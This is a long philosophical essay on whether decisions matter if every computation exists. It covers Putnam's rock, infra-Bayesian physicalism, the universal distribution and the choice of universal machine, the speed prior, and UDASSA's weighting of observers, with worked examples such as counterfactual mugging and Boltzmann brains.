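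It seems odd, though, to treat these readings as places where the agent acts. If the agent had returned "walk on" instead, the rock would still have gone through s1, s2, s3 and s4, and we would have changed the labels. Only the mapping depends on the decision, because whoever draws it up has to know what the agent's program does. Petroncini, in *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, contrasts this with a computer chip, where the rule for reading voltages as zeros and ones is fixed before anyone runs a program. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* applies Putnam's method to a list of whole numbers. If we pair the number 1 with the first step of a program, 2 with the second and so on, the list "implements" any program, but the mapping only lists the program's steps.

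### If everything exists already

Someone who holds the all-computations view can accept Putnam's conclusion and deny that it matters. If every computation already exists, the simulated town exists whether or not anyone can interpret a rock as running it, so the conclusion doesn't have the alarming implication that rocks bring vast numbers of minds into existence. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* takes this approach. In that paper, the "execution" of a computation doesn't refer to physical existence, and the probability of an experience falls exponentially as its computation becomes more complex to specify. The problem is then how much weight each computation has, and whether any of that weight comes from the rock.

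If shorter programs get more weight, computations read into arbitrary objects get very little. Suppose a program finds a town in a rock by listing a label for every stage of the rock. For a million stages with patternless labels, the list takes at least a million bits, which is no shorter than writing out the labels without the rock. The program could instead run the town's own program and pair each step with a stage of the rock, but the town's program already produces the town without the pairing. If describing the rock takes only 200 extra bits, and each bit halves the weight, the program that includes the rock has about 6 × 10^−61 of the weight of the town's program alone.

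A robot's computer is different because one short rule for reading its voltages works for every step, however long the computer runs. *Summary of UDASSA* uses a similar point to argue that most of an observer's weight comes from programs that generate a universe and then locate the observer in it.

Weights also answer Egan's objection to dust theory, which relies on counting arrangements. There may well be billions of chaotic arrangements for each orderly one, but the orderly ones can still have more weight in total if they are much simpler to describe.

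### Has the problem only moved?

Members of the "everything" list discussed implementation in the summer of 1999. To judge whether a system runs a computation, Mallah proposed looking at the simplest algorithm that maps one to the other. Unlike Chalmers's fixed regions, this would allow a computation's parts to move, as neurons may when they grow. But *Re: implementations*, a message in that discussion, points out that the proposal needs a unique measure of simplicity for algorithms, and that Mallah had to add ad hoc rules to get a unique answer.

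Another message, *Re: Why no white talking rabbits?*, argues that if we can't say when one universe simulates another, we also can't say for certain whether a given program produces a given universe. This seems to undercut Schmidhuber's whole proposal. For example, a program that only counts 1, 2, 3 and so on could be read as producing our universe. Besides knowing that every program runs, we need to know what each one contains, and the calculation that gave S a reason to rescue the child assumed that we did.

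Putting weights on the mappings doesn't determine what S should do, because we could choose the weights as freely as the mappings. Suppose that in one programming language, the reading in which the child's fate follows S's output takes 10 bits, and the reading in which the output's effect is reversed takes 13. The straightforward reading then has eight times the weight, and S should rescue the child. But someone could design a language with a very short instruction for "reverse what S does". The lengths would then be swapped, and S should walk on. An agent that may pick its language after seeing the options can justify either choice.

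A measure still leaves much less freedom than liberal implementation does. Liberal implementation allows a new mapping for every object and every run, but an agent with a measure has to choose one language and use it for everything. A language that gives reversal a short code does so in every decision the agent faces, and leaves fewer short codes for other instructions. Once the language is fixed, each option has a definite total.

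On the all-computations view, decisions therefore still matter for an agent that already has a measure over computations. The view doesn't help an agent choose that measure, and the choice of universal machine is also partly arbitrary.

### Kosoy's test

Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead restricts which computations a universe runs. Kosoy and Appel (2021) developed it in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* as a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one an ordinary Bayesian agent has, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. It can therefore be uncertain what a program will output without assigning a probability to each output.

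Each of its hypotheses covers the physical world and the outputs of programs together. For example, a hypothesis might be that the number on a certain screen matches the output of a certain program. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), Vanessa Kosoy explained informally that a universe runs a program if the universe would look different depending on the program's output.

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a hypothesis connects the output to the colour of a lamp.

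| | Lamp is green | Lamp is red |
|---|---|---|
| If the program outputs 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the program outputs 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.4, which is the overlap between the two distributions. According to the theory, the probability that this universe is not running the program is at most 0.4. The universe would certainly be running it if the distributions didn't overlap, and there would be no evidence that it was if they were identical.

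Putnam's rock fails the test because it goes through the same stages whatever S returns, so its distributions are identical. A robot that runs S passes, because its arms move differently depending on what S returns. An agent can locate itself in the same way. In Filan's interview, Kosoy gave the example of asking whether a hypothesis predicts that you will see a red room. You can compare two cases, such as your program raising its left hand on seeing a red room and raising its right. If the universe would look different in the two cases, it is running your program with a red room as the input.

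This is close to the logical dependence that updateless decision theory (UDT) uses, but Kosoy and Appel treat memory differently. UDT makes an agent responsible for every instance that receives a given input, including one created with false memories. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a remembered history counts only if the universe also ran the agent at each earlier point in it. They argue that an agent can't learn unless it trusts its memory.

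The number of copies of an agent also doesn't matter in Kosoy's theory. She asked Filan to imagine two servers running the same AI in different rooms, then side by side, and then a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. There is no clear point at which two copies become one. In her theory, a universe either runs the agent with a certain input or doesn't, possibly with some probability in between.

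The original theory can show that a universe is running a program, but never that it isn't, because a closer look might reveal some small feature that depends on the program's output. It therefore can't fully exclude the rock. It also requires agents to treat running more computations as at least as good as running fewer, so creating a separate world full of misery could never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel called this an "odd state of affairs". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents a new version that removes this requirement and makes it possible to conclude that some programs are not running.

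Oddly, what counts as running a program in the new version depends partly on what the agent knows. In a universe with only one possible physical state, nothing can vary with a program's output. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that this universe is not running the program, while an agent whose hypothesis specifies the output concludes that it is. The original theory also depends on the agent's knowledge, since every universe counts as running a sum whose answer the agent is sure of. Kosoy and Appel suggest that there may still be an objective fact about what a universe runs, because the agent is part of the universe, and once it has learned the answer, the universe contains that information. They haven't yet proved this.

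### What the test would cost

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, something exists only if a universe runs the relevant computation. "Every computation exists" would then be a claim about physics. It would be true if our universe were a machine that runs every program by dovetailing, and probably false otherwise. The all-computations view would therefore lose its main attraction, which is that it leaves less to explain.

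An agent using the theory would also pay little attention to the possibility that its universe runs every computation. Kosoy and Appel observe that hypotheses with too many copies of the agent usually have little influence on its policy, because "whatever you do, everything happens anyway". The agent accepts part of the indifference argument and bases its choice on the other hypotheses, where that choice makes more difference.

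A supporter of the all-computations view could use the test without accepting the claim about existence. They would treat each program's successive states as its physics and ask whether those states would differ if S returned something else. The program that only counts would fail, and the simulated town would pass. This would identify the programs in which the child's fate depends on S, without requiring anyone to choose a mapping.

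The supporter would still have to say what "if S returned something else" means when S's output is a mathematical fact. Infra-Bayesian agents start with a set of distributions that allows for either output and keep only those in which S returns the one under consideration. This requires that the agent doesn't already know what S returns. The supporter would also have to stop giving extra weight to exact copies, whereas in *Summary of UDASSA* more copies mean more measure. And the test identifies which programs contain S, but not how much each one counts. To set those weights, Kosoy recommended to Filan a prior that favours simple hypotheses, similar to the universal distribution.

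## How are computations weighted, and does the choice of universal machine matter?

Imagine tossing a coin for each bit of a program and then running the result on a universal Turing machine. Any particular three-bit program comes up with probability 1/8, and each further bit halves the chance. The universal distribution, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as a general method of prediction, gives a string x the combined probability of all the programs that output it:

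P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and the sum covers every p that outputs x. No program may be the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where each program ends. This rule also keeps the weights from adding up to more than one.

A toy machine with only five programs shows how the sum works.

| Program | Chance of tossing it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1111 |
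| 10 | 1/4 | 0101 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 1111 |
| 1110 | 1/16 | 0110 |
| 1111 | 1/16 | none, because it runs forever |

The string 1111 has a weight of 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 because two programs produce it, a very short one and a longer one. The string 0101 has a weight of 1/4, and 0110 has 1/16. The remaining 1/16 isn't assigned to any string.

Nobody can compute a universal machine's weights exactly, since that would require knowing which of its infinitely many programs eventually stop. But we can approach the weights from below by running all the programs in parallel and adding each one's contribution when it stops. For a universe whose history never ends, we sum over the programs whose output begins with the stretch of history that interests us.

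### The cost of translation

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each has its own universal distribution. Suppose machine U can run any program written for machine V if we put a 20-bit translator in front of it. Every program for V then becomes a program for U that is 20 bits longer and has the same output. Each extra bit halves the weight, so U gives every string at least 1/1,048,576 of the weight that V gives it. In general, if the shortest translator has c bits,

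P_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × P_V(x)

This is the invariance theorem. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x, so the same limit of about a million to one applies to a string of ten symbols and to the history of an entire universe. A translator in the other direction limits how much larger U's weights can be.

If both translators take 20 bits, U could give one universe a million times more weight than V does, and another universe a million times less. The ratio of the two universes' weights would then differ between the machines by a factor of about a trillion. The choice of machine could even affect the odds of a coin toss. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, a message to the "everything" list, Finney (2005) worried that one machine might make heads more likely and another tails, although "they can't both be right".

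The theorem also sets no limit on c. Markus Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. On an ordinary machine, a string recording a million coin tosses probably has no program much shorter than itself, so its weight is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine could print this string whenever its program is 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is universal, since it can run any of the first machine's programs with one extra bit, but it gives the string a weight of at least 1/2. The theorem still holds, but the constant for running the second machine's programs on the ordinary one is about a million bits.

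Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that if we fix two machines and consider longer and longer strings, the length of the shortest program divided by the length of the string becomes the same on both. But if we fix the string first, we can then choose machines that make the gap between them as large as we like. An agent comparing two particular universes is in the second situation.

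### Why the constant usually doesn't matter

People who use the universal distribution for prediction usually don't worry much about the choice of machine, because evidence soon outweighs any constant factor it adds to a hypothesis's weight. Suppose a machine gives hypothesis A a million times the weight of hypothesis B, but each observation is twice as likely under B. Each observation then halves the ratio of A's weight to B's. After 20 observations the two weights are about equal, and after 30 B has about a thousand times the weight of A.

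*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats the choice of machine as an issue only for short sequences of data. It suggests putting what we already know, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data so that the sequence is never short. It concludes that the machine then has little effect on predictions. *Realism about the external world* (2026) goes further and counts something as a prediction of its theory only if it holds on every universal machine. One such prediction is that the probability of another 1 approaches certainty as an unbroken run of 1s gets longer.

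*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) raises two difficulties. The first is that "eventually" may be a long time. On a natural machine, the shortest program for an endless row of zeros is shorter than the one for ten zeros followed by ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, so after ten zeros we would expect a one. For any number of zeros we have seen, there is a machine on which a one is more likely to come next.

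The second difficulty is that nobody can compute the universal distribution, so real agents have to use approximations, and these need not agree even in the long run. For any computable method of prediction, we can write a program that runs the method at every step and outputs whichever symbol the method assigns the lower probability. The method then gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Two approximations can rule out different sequences in this way. Neth cites a theorem on which two such agents must allow that the same evidence could drive them towards complete disagreement. The usual defence of the constant therefore works less well for real agents than for an ideal reasoner that could compute the distribution.

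### Re-running a bet on two machines

An updateless agent has a further problem, even if it can compute everything. In the example above, evidence gradually reduced A's lead by changing the weights. An updateless agent never changes the weights, so evidence cannot reduce A's lead in this way.

In the counterfactual mugging, Omega asks S for $100 if a coin lands heads, and gives S $10,000 if it lands tails and Omega predicted that S would pay after heads. Suppose the heads-universe and the tails-universe are separate programs, Omega predicts perfectly, and each universe gets nearly all its weight from its shortest program. These two programs are equally long on machine V, but the one for the tails-universe is 20 bits longer on machine W.

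| | Machine V | Machine W |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the heads program | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Length of the tails program | 100 bits | 120 bits |
| Weight of tails, if heads counts as 1 | 1 | about 1/1,000,000 |
| Weighted cost of paying | $100 | $100 |
| Weighted gain from paying | $10,000 | about 1 cent |
| What S does | pays | refuses |

S's choice depends on the constant, whereas an agent that updates refuses on either machine. Evidence about the coin can't remove this dependence, because S would give the tails-universe the same weight even after watching a recording of the toss.

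Seven extra bits, enough to store one letter in standard ASCII, will change S's decision, so it doesn't take 20. Paying is worthwhile as long as the tails-universe has more than 1/100 of the weight of the heads-universe. Six extra bits leave it with 1/64 of that weight, and seven leave it with 1/128.

A machine that treats the two sides of a coin so differently would be odd, because both histories follow from the same laws and differ only in one toss. Universes with different laws have no such symmetry. In the toy multiverse with the predictor, S returns A only if P1 has a weight of more than 1/3, even though S's evidence rules out P1. P1 could have completely different physics from P2 and P3. If another machine needs one more bit for P1's program and the same number as before for the others, P1's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and S returns B.

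In many decisions, S can ignore the constant as safely as anyone else. In the urn case, only the worlds that matched S's observations mattered, so S gave the same answers as Bayes's rule. If a long record of observations strongly favours some of these worlds over others, the choice of machine makes little difference. The constant becomes a problem when S's choice also affects worlds that the evidence rules out.

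S also can't use the remedy of prepending all of science to the data, because it would then rely only on weights conditional on what it knows, which amounts to updating.

The choice of universal machine matters more for decisions than for predictions. Sterkenburg argues that the universal distribution predicts reliably because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and he doubts that its preference for simplicity adds anything. Every universal machine yields a distribution that does this. But whether S should pay Omega depends on how much weight each world has.

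### Machines that make any policy look best

Updating doesn't always protect an agent from a bad choice of universal machine. AIXI, Hutter's reward-seeking agent, starts with a universal distribution over environments and updates on everything it observes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that a suitably chosen machine can make AIXI do almost anything.

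For any computable policy, even a bad one, Leike and Hutter constructed a universal distribution that gives half its weight to a particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives it any reward again once it deviates. An agent that follows the policy sees exactly what it would see in a normal environment, so its observations never count as evidence against this one. It deviates only if it expects almost no reward from continuing. In one example, the policy guesses only every third bit of a sequence correctly. The agent follows it and scores 1/3, although tossing a coin would score 1/2.

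An agent that explored more could discover that the threat was empty, but it would have to take what looked like a terrible risk. Leike and Hutter call this distribution a "dogmatic prior". The translator that lets the dogmatic machine run ordinary programs can be only about ten bits long if the agent gives up the policy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, so it can also be fairly short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing".

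Their other construction makes every policy equally good for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. Each program for the machine starts with one extra bit for each of these steps, and a 1 makes the machine reverse the agent's action at that step before passing it on. Both values of each bit have the same weight, so on average each action has exactly the same effect as its opposite.

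This universal machine recreates the case of Roz and Lisa. The updateless reply to Heller needed the programs that reverse S's output to have less weight than those that follow it, and on this machine they don't. Results about AIXI don't automatically apply to S, because AIXI updates on everything and S doesn't update at all. But the reversal works here by giving actions no effect on average, whether or not the agent updates.

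Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural, and hope such results will help people find a natural one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third bad machine and concludes that "there can be no invariance theorem" for AIXI. We could exclude such machines by allowing only those with short translators to and from some reference machine, but we would still have to choose the reference machine.

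### The search for a natural machine

Finney hoped that one universal machine would someday prove to be the obvious choice, with all the others as variants of it, but admitted this seemed unlikely. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, was more pessimistic. He asked what would justify choosing one machine over another, and wrote that we "don't even know what that justification might look like".

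Müller tried to provide one. His machine that prints a million coin tosses needs only one extra bit to imitate an ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. This suggests that unnatural machines are hard for other machines to imitate. Müller therefore imagined a random walk among universal machines. The walk can start at any of them, and the machine is fed random bits. After each bit, the machine will treat the rest of its input as some machine would, perhaps a different one, and if that machine is universal, the walk moves there. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights for the machines. Averaging over the machines with these weights would then give every string a weight that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

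Müller proved that no such shares exist for the set of all universal machines. His proof uses an endless chain of machines, in which the first reads one bit, the second reads two, the third reads three, and so on. If all the bits are zeros, the walk returns to an ordinary machine. Otherwise it moves to the next machine in the chain. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the chance of never leaving is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 and so on, or about 0.29. With at least that probability, the walk continues down the chain forever, so it doesn't settle anywhere. Müller compared the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

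Smaller sets of machines can have stable shares, but someone has to choose the set. Müller's second proof shows why this choice is hard to avoid. Renaming any machine's outputs, for example by swapping every 0 and 1, gives another machine, and the random walk has no bias toward either. If the set includes a machine under every possible renaming, each string must have the same weight as infinitely many others. As in the infinite lottery, that weight can only be zero.

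He concluded that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine would fail too, because we can always describe the same physical things with different strings. For example, a file describing a gas might list the particles' positions before their velocities or after them. His theorem covers only his own method, and his argument for the wider conclusion is informal. Still, anyone who rejects that conclusion has to explain why one way of describing things is privileged, which is much like explaining why one machine is. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer, that any class of machines with good properties for prediction must exclude some of the possible weights. This condition is necessary but doesn't identify the class.

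Universal machines may not help us choose weights at all, because choosing a machine is just another way of choosing a prior. Sterkenburg describes a theorem that varying the universal machine gives exactly the same distributions as assigning positive weights to hypotheses directly, as long as a computer can calculate the weights.

### Weighing by time

Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which weights a universe by how long it takes to compute as well as by how short its program is. He started from a method that runs all programs in phases and produces each universe as quickly as the fastest program for it, up to a constant factor. In *on formally describable universes and measures*, Schmidhuber (2000) explained to the "everything" list that the universes this method can't compute by phase *i* together get a weight of about 2^(−*i*). Everything that takes more than a million steps therefore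 shares about a millionth of the weight.

The speed prior implies that the probability of our universe lasting 2^*n* times as long as it has so far is at most 2^(−*n*), which gives less than one chance in a thousand that it will last 1,024 times as long. The universal distribution implies no such limit, because a program that runs for a trillion years can be as short as one that stops after a second.

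But the speed prior doesn't settle which machine to use, since the number of steps a computation takes also depends on the machine. Schmidhuber justified the prior by the limited resources of "whoever calculated our universe". On the all-computations view, nobody calculated it, so no one's limited resources count against a slow universe. An agent drawn to both measures has to choose a measure as well as a machine, and a slow universe may matter a great deal under one measure and very little under the other.

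The freedom to choose a measure weakens the main argument for the all-computations view, which was that it leaves less to explain. Mazer (2001), in *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"*, noted that the view replaces the question of why these laws of physics hold and not others with "why this global measure and not some other?" In the same discussion, Michiel de Jong suggested treating the universal distribution as an approximation to every candidate measure instead of as the true one. That is reasonable for prediction, because the universal distribution matches every computable candidate to within a constant factor. It doesn't help S decide whether to pay Omega, because that decision depends on the constant.

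### Universes that no program can produce

Every measure so far gives weight only to what programs can produce. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, objected to this with a story in which aliens offer to sell us black boxes that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this for all programs, so a real box of this kind, called a halting oracle, would have to rely on physics that no program can reproduce. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of, and it never makes a mistake. A person would be sceptical but could be persuaded. The AI that protects Earth from fraud uses the universal distribution, which gives such boxes a probability of zero, so it insists that the sample has been lucky. No evidence can change its mind, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

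Ben Goertzel (2005), an AI researcher on the list, replied that a finite mind cannot distinguish something uncomputable from something it merely lacks the resources to compute. The mind has the same evidence for both, so it should give them the same probability.

Goertzel's reply is stronger than the story suggests, because the AI has a better explanation than luck. Suppose the scientists test the box on programs of up to 30 bits, of which there are about two billion. Anyone who knows exactly how many of these programs eventually stop can find out which ones do by running them all in parallel until that many have stopped. The rest never will. The number takes only 31 bits to write down, so adding about 31 bits to the description of a computable universe could give it a box that passes every one of these tests. Explaining the box's answers by luck takes up to one bit per question, so after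 a few hundred questions the AI should think this kind of box far more likely. It would then expect the box to keep working for programs of up to 30 bits, but not for programs of every length. The speed prior rules out this explanation in practice, because some programs of this size could run for an unimaginably long time before stopping.

Dai (2009) returned to the problem four years later with a more general argument in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Dai considered the first string to which any given distribution assigns less than some tiny probability. That phrase is a short description of the string, so a distribution that favours strings with short descriptions should give it a reasonable weight, but by definition this one doesn't. Abram Demski, who was also looking for a broader distribution, suspected that the description is ill-defined. Dai answered that it is well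 defined for any particular distribution that is itself well defined.

Yudkowsky replied that the universal distribution is meant to do at least about as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, not to claim that the universe is computable. A scientist who comes to believe in the oracle presumably reasons in a way that a computer could reproduce, so her method is already part of the mixture. Suppose forecasters are scored by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If the scientist's method has a weight of 1/1,024 in the mixture, the universal distribution's score is never more than ten bits below hers, however many predictions they make and whatever the universe is like.

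Dai looked for ways round this guarantee. He imagined an opponent who uses an oracle to find which symbol the universal distribution favours and always produces the other one. Guessing 0 every time would then be right infinitely more often than following the distribution. Yudkowsky answered that the distribution's probabilities would approach 50%, so it would lose only a finite amount by the logarithmic score. Dai also pointed out that people can reason about numbers that nobody can compute. Someone may see that a bet is worth taking because the prize is large enough to outweigh the odds against winning, without being able to calculate either. He saw no reason to stop looking for something better than the universal distribution.

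Giving the machine a halting oracle doesn't solve the problem, because no machine with such an oracle can determine, for every machine of its own kind, whether it will halt. A measure based on these machines gives zero weight to a more powerful oracle that could. Instead of moving to ever more powerful machines, Dai proposed a measure over descriptions in the language of set theory, in which mathematicians can define far more than a computer can produce. If the language has *n* symbols, a description of length *l* adds *n*^(−*l*) to the weight of whatever it describes. With ten symbols, a three-symbol description adds 1/1,000. A halting oracle has a finite description in set theory, so it gets some weight.

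Dai soon found that this measure has a gap too, because it gives zero weight to a device that could decide whether any statement of set theory is true. Such a device would have no finite description in that language. There are also many formal set theories, so the question of which universal machine to use becomes the question of which set theory to use.

Yudkowsky's guarantee is about prediction, but an agent also has to decide how much to care about what happens in a universe with an oracle. Dai argued in 2007 that anyone who isn't certain such universes are impossible needs a measure that gives them some weight. The universal distribution gives zero weight to the complete, endless history of a universe that keeps consulting an oracle, but it gives some weight to every finite part of that history, because a program can list the events one by one. So if S cares what happens to people in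 such a universe over the next billion years, it can take them into account. But if S cares whether their oracle is real, the universal distribution can't account for that, because every program that contributes weight contains only an imitation.

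## What follows if observers are weighted by how briefly they can be described?

The universal distribution gives each universe a weight, but it doesn't divide that weight among the people who live there. UDASSA, which Dai proposed in 1999 and later gave up, applies the distribution directly to observers. Finney (2005) stated it as two assumptions in *UD + ASSA*, a July 2005 reply to Bruno Marchal's request that members of the "everything" list summarize their favourite theories.

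Finney's first assumption was that only information patterns exist. These include whole numbers, universes and observers, and the universal distribution gives each a weight. He then divided an observer's life into observer-moments, each so short that nothing in the experience noticeably changes. His second assumption was that you should treat your present observer-moment as a random pick from all observer-moments, with heavier ones more likely.

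### Finding one observer in a universe

A program could output your present observer-moment by listing everything you see, feel and remember, but the list would be very long. Finney thought a two-part program would usually be shorter. The first part generates a universe with simple laws, and the second finds you in it.

Suppose the first part takes 300 bits and the universe contains 1,000 people who are all equally easy to find. The second part then needs about ten bits to specify one of them, because ten bits can form 1,024 different strings. Each person therefore gets about a thousandth of the universe's weight.

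Hutter reached a similar rule by asking how to compare theories of everything. He adds up the bits needed to describe the initial conditions, the laws, and the observer's location, and prefers the theory with the smallest total. Making space a thousand times bigger adds only about ten bits to the observer's location, so a simple theory with a huge universe can beat a complicated theory with a small one.

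An example from *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (Nelson, 2007) shows why the second part matters. It describes a universe of uniform gas in which random motion has briefly assembled everything we see and will soon scatter it again. The laws of that universe are very simple, so someone who weighs only the first part of the program has no reason to doubt that they live there. But picking out one rare accident in so much gas takes many more bits, which reduces its weight.

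### Infinitely many people

If a universe contains infinitely many people with your experiences, they can't share its weight equally, for the same reason that infinitely many universes can't have equal weight. UDASSA gives smaller shares to people whose locations take more bits to specify.

One simple code is a person's number in binary, preceded by one 0 for each binary digit after the first, so that the machine can detect where the number ends. The number 1 is written as 1, 2 as 010 and 4 as 00100.

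| Person's number | Bits needed | Share of each person | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 to 7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8 to 15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The shares add up to one even if the list never ends. But person 1 counts 64 times as much as person 8, although the two may be exactly alike.

Nelson suggested that UDASSA might also help with the Doomsday argument, in which our early place in human history is evidence that humanity will end soon. Someone in a small early population is easier to find than someone in the middle of a galactic empire, so an early place would be less surprising. The table shows that this effect can be too strong. If people were numbered in order of birth, the first 15 would have 15/16 of the weight, and anyone born after billions of others should be astonished to be so late. A code whose weights fall more slowly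 would make our place less surprising, but then how surprised we should be depends on the code.

### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that random motion assembles from scattered particles, complete with false memories. It usually falls apart at once. If the universe lasts long enough after its stars burn out, Boltzmann brains with your memories will vastly outnumber your brain on Earth. Someone who gives every copy equal weight should then expect to be a Boltzmann brain and to fall apart within a second.

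*Law without law* (2017) considers a universe in which about 10^90 of these brains contain a perfect copy of the state of an observer, Bob. It treats Bob as the state itself, not as any of the objects that contain it, so asking which object he "really" is has no meaning. He should base his expectations about what comes next on the universal distribution's probability for each continuation given his present state, regardless of how many brains contain that state.

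UDASSA does count copies, so its usual answer to the Boltzmann brain problem is that these brains take more bits to locate. Suppose one appears at an arbitrary moment around the year 10^1,000,000. Writing down the year would take more than three million bits, whereas the number of years since the Big Bang takes about 34.

However, a program could specify a Boltzmann brain without its full address, by finding the ordinary Bob and then searching the later chaos for the first brain that matches him. If the search instruction takes 20 bits, that Boltzmann brain has about a millionth of Bob's weight, which is far more than its full address would give it. *Law without law* mentions a program that scans the universe for a record of an observer's state, and notes that it would most probably stop at a Boltzmann brain. On a universal machine with a very short code for such searches, the Boltzmann brain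 might outweigh Bob.

David Matolcsi gives a more practical answer in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026). He spreads his concern over several collections of worlds and limits how much value each can contribute. In collections that consist mostly of Boltzmann brains, almost none of the brains have orderly experiences, so the decisions of an agent with orderly experiences have almost no effect there. Its decisions have much more effect in collections where ordinary people have most of the weight, so it should act as if it were an ordinary person. A reader observed that this conclusion depends largely on the limit on each collection, and that the limit doesn't depend on any particular view of what the weights are.

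The problem isn't settled. A revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which discusses an approach much like the one in *Law without law*, warns against claiming that the approach has eliminated the problem for cosmology as a whole. It reports that researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether the approach resolves such paradoxes.

### People who are easier to find

The unequal weights can lead people into bad bets. Suppose two identical people wake up in rooms 1 and 2, and the shortest program finds them by room number. According to the table, the person in room 1 has four times the weight of the person in room 2, so each should be 80% confident of being in room 1. A bet that wins $1 in room 1 and loses $3 in room 2 then seems worth 20 cents. Both people accept it, and together they lose $2 every time.

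If the universe is infinite, some people must weigh less than others who are exactly like them, however the shortest program picks people out. A supporter could reply that the program probably doesn't use room numbers, but any other method would also give unequal weights.

People could also try to make themselves easier to find. Nelson credited Yudkowsky with the example of someone who spends resources on a unique arrow pointing at themselves. Suppose your coordinates take 200 bits, but "the person under the biggest arrow" takes only 60. The arrow would multiply your weight by 2^140, or about 10^42. Nelson thought it a serious problem that UDASSA seems to recommend such things today, not only in some imaginary future.

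Dai no longer supported UDASSA, but he didn't find this example especially damaging. He replied that the theory implies you should prefer having an arrow, all else equal, but that the resources might do more good elsewhere and it isn't clear how much weight an arrow would add. This is a good reply for an ordinary arrow, because a large universe would contain many arrows, and specifying yours might take as many bits as specifying you. It is less convincing for a civilization that could build the biggest arrow anywhere, since saving even ten bits would multiply its weight by about a thousand.

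Matolcsi discusses a race of this kind, in which civilizations compete to build the largest obelisk. In another of his examples, people write the equation of a world they like all over the galaxies. "Run the most common text in this universe" would then be a short program for that world, however long its own program was. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* gives no extra weight for such tricks. Matolcsi treats the weights as part of his values and doesn't think they have to be mathematically elegant. He acknowledges the danger that he could adjust the weights in each puzzle until he got the answer he wanted.

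UDASSA does answer a puzzle about a simulated person whose computer is two atoms thick. Someone peels the computer into two working computers, each one atom thick. If the two thin computers together count for more than the thick one did, peeling them apart created something of moral importance, but as with Kosoy's two servers, there is no clear point at which that happens. If the shortest program finds the person by position, it can point to either layer both before and after the split, so the total weight never changes. But then a simulated person should pay to move to a thicker computer, even though they would never notice the difference.

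### Which program finds you?

All these examples assume a particular way of finding people, and nobody knows what the shortest way is. Suppose ten prisoners are in a row of cells, with cell numbers and window sizes both increasing from left to right. A program that looks for low numbers favours the left end, and a program that looks for big windows favours the right. Someone who doesn't know which program is shorter can give each prisoner a probability of 1/10, but those equal probabilities come from ordinary ignorance, not from the universal distribution. Giving everyone the same probability also doesn't work for an infinite row.

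It isn't obvious that the program should find a person. Finney acknowledged that his rule seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3, and replied that we should consider only patterns similar to ourselves in nature and complexity. This brings back a reference class, the difficulty that led Dai to the oracle of 2001. Marchal similarly complained in the discussion with Nelson that definitions of "observer" tend to imply that he should have been a bacterium.

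Finney also left open how one observer-moment relates to the next. Suppose someone copies you at noon, and at one o'clock copies the copy. At two o'clock there are three of you. The probability that you will be the original is 1/3 if you give each of the three an equal chance, but 1/2 if you follow the copying one step at a time. UDASSA weights each moment separately, so it doesn't determine which probability you should use at noon.

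Nelson looked for evidence that could count against the theory. An ordinary Turing machine computes the points of space and time one after another, so he thought the inhabitants of a universe it computed might see signs of that order. But our universe looks much the same everywhere and in every direction. Dai replied that the order might exist only inside the program, where no inhabitant could see it.

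### A die and ninety copies

Dai's own argument against UDASSA, from September 2007, doesn't depend on which program is used to locate you. In it, a mad scientist has destroyed your brain while scanning it and now runs you as a computer simulation. You can't escape, but he will support your spouse and children if you win a game. He throws a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and you guess whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. All the copies run identically, so they all give the same answer.

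We can treat the ten possible throws as ten universes with equal weight. Together they contain 100 copies of you, 91 of them in the universe where the die landed on 0. If your observer-moment were picked at random from these copies, the probability that the die landed on 0 would be 0.91.

| Your answer | Copies that are right | Universes in which your family gets support |
|---|---|---|
| "It landed on 0" | 91 of 100 | 1 of 10 |
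| "It didn't land on 0" | 9 of 100 | 9 of 10 |

Dai would answer that it didn't land on 0, because he wants his family to have support in as many universes as possible, and the number of copies makes no difference to them.

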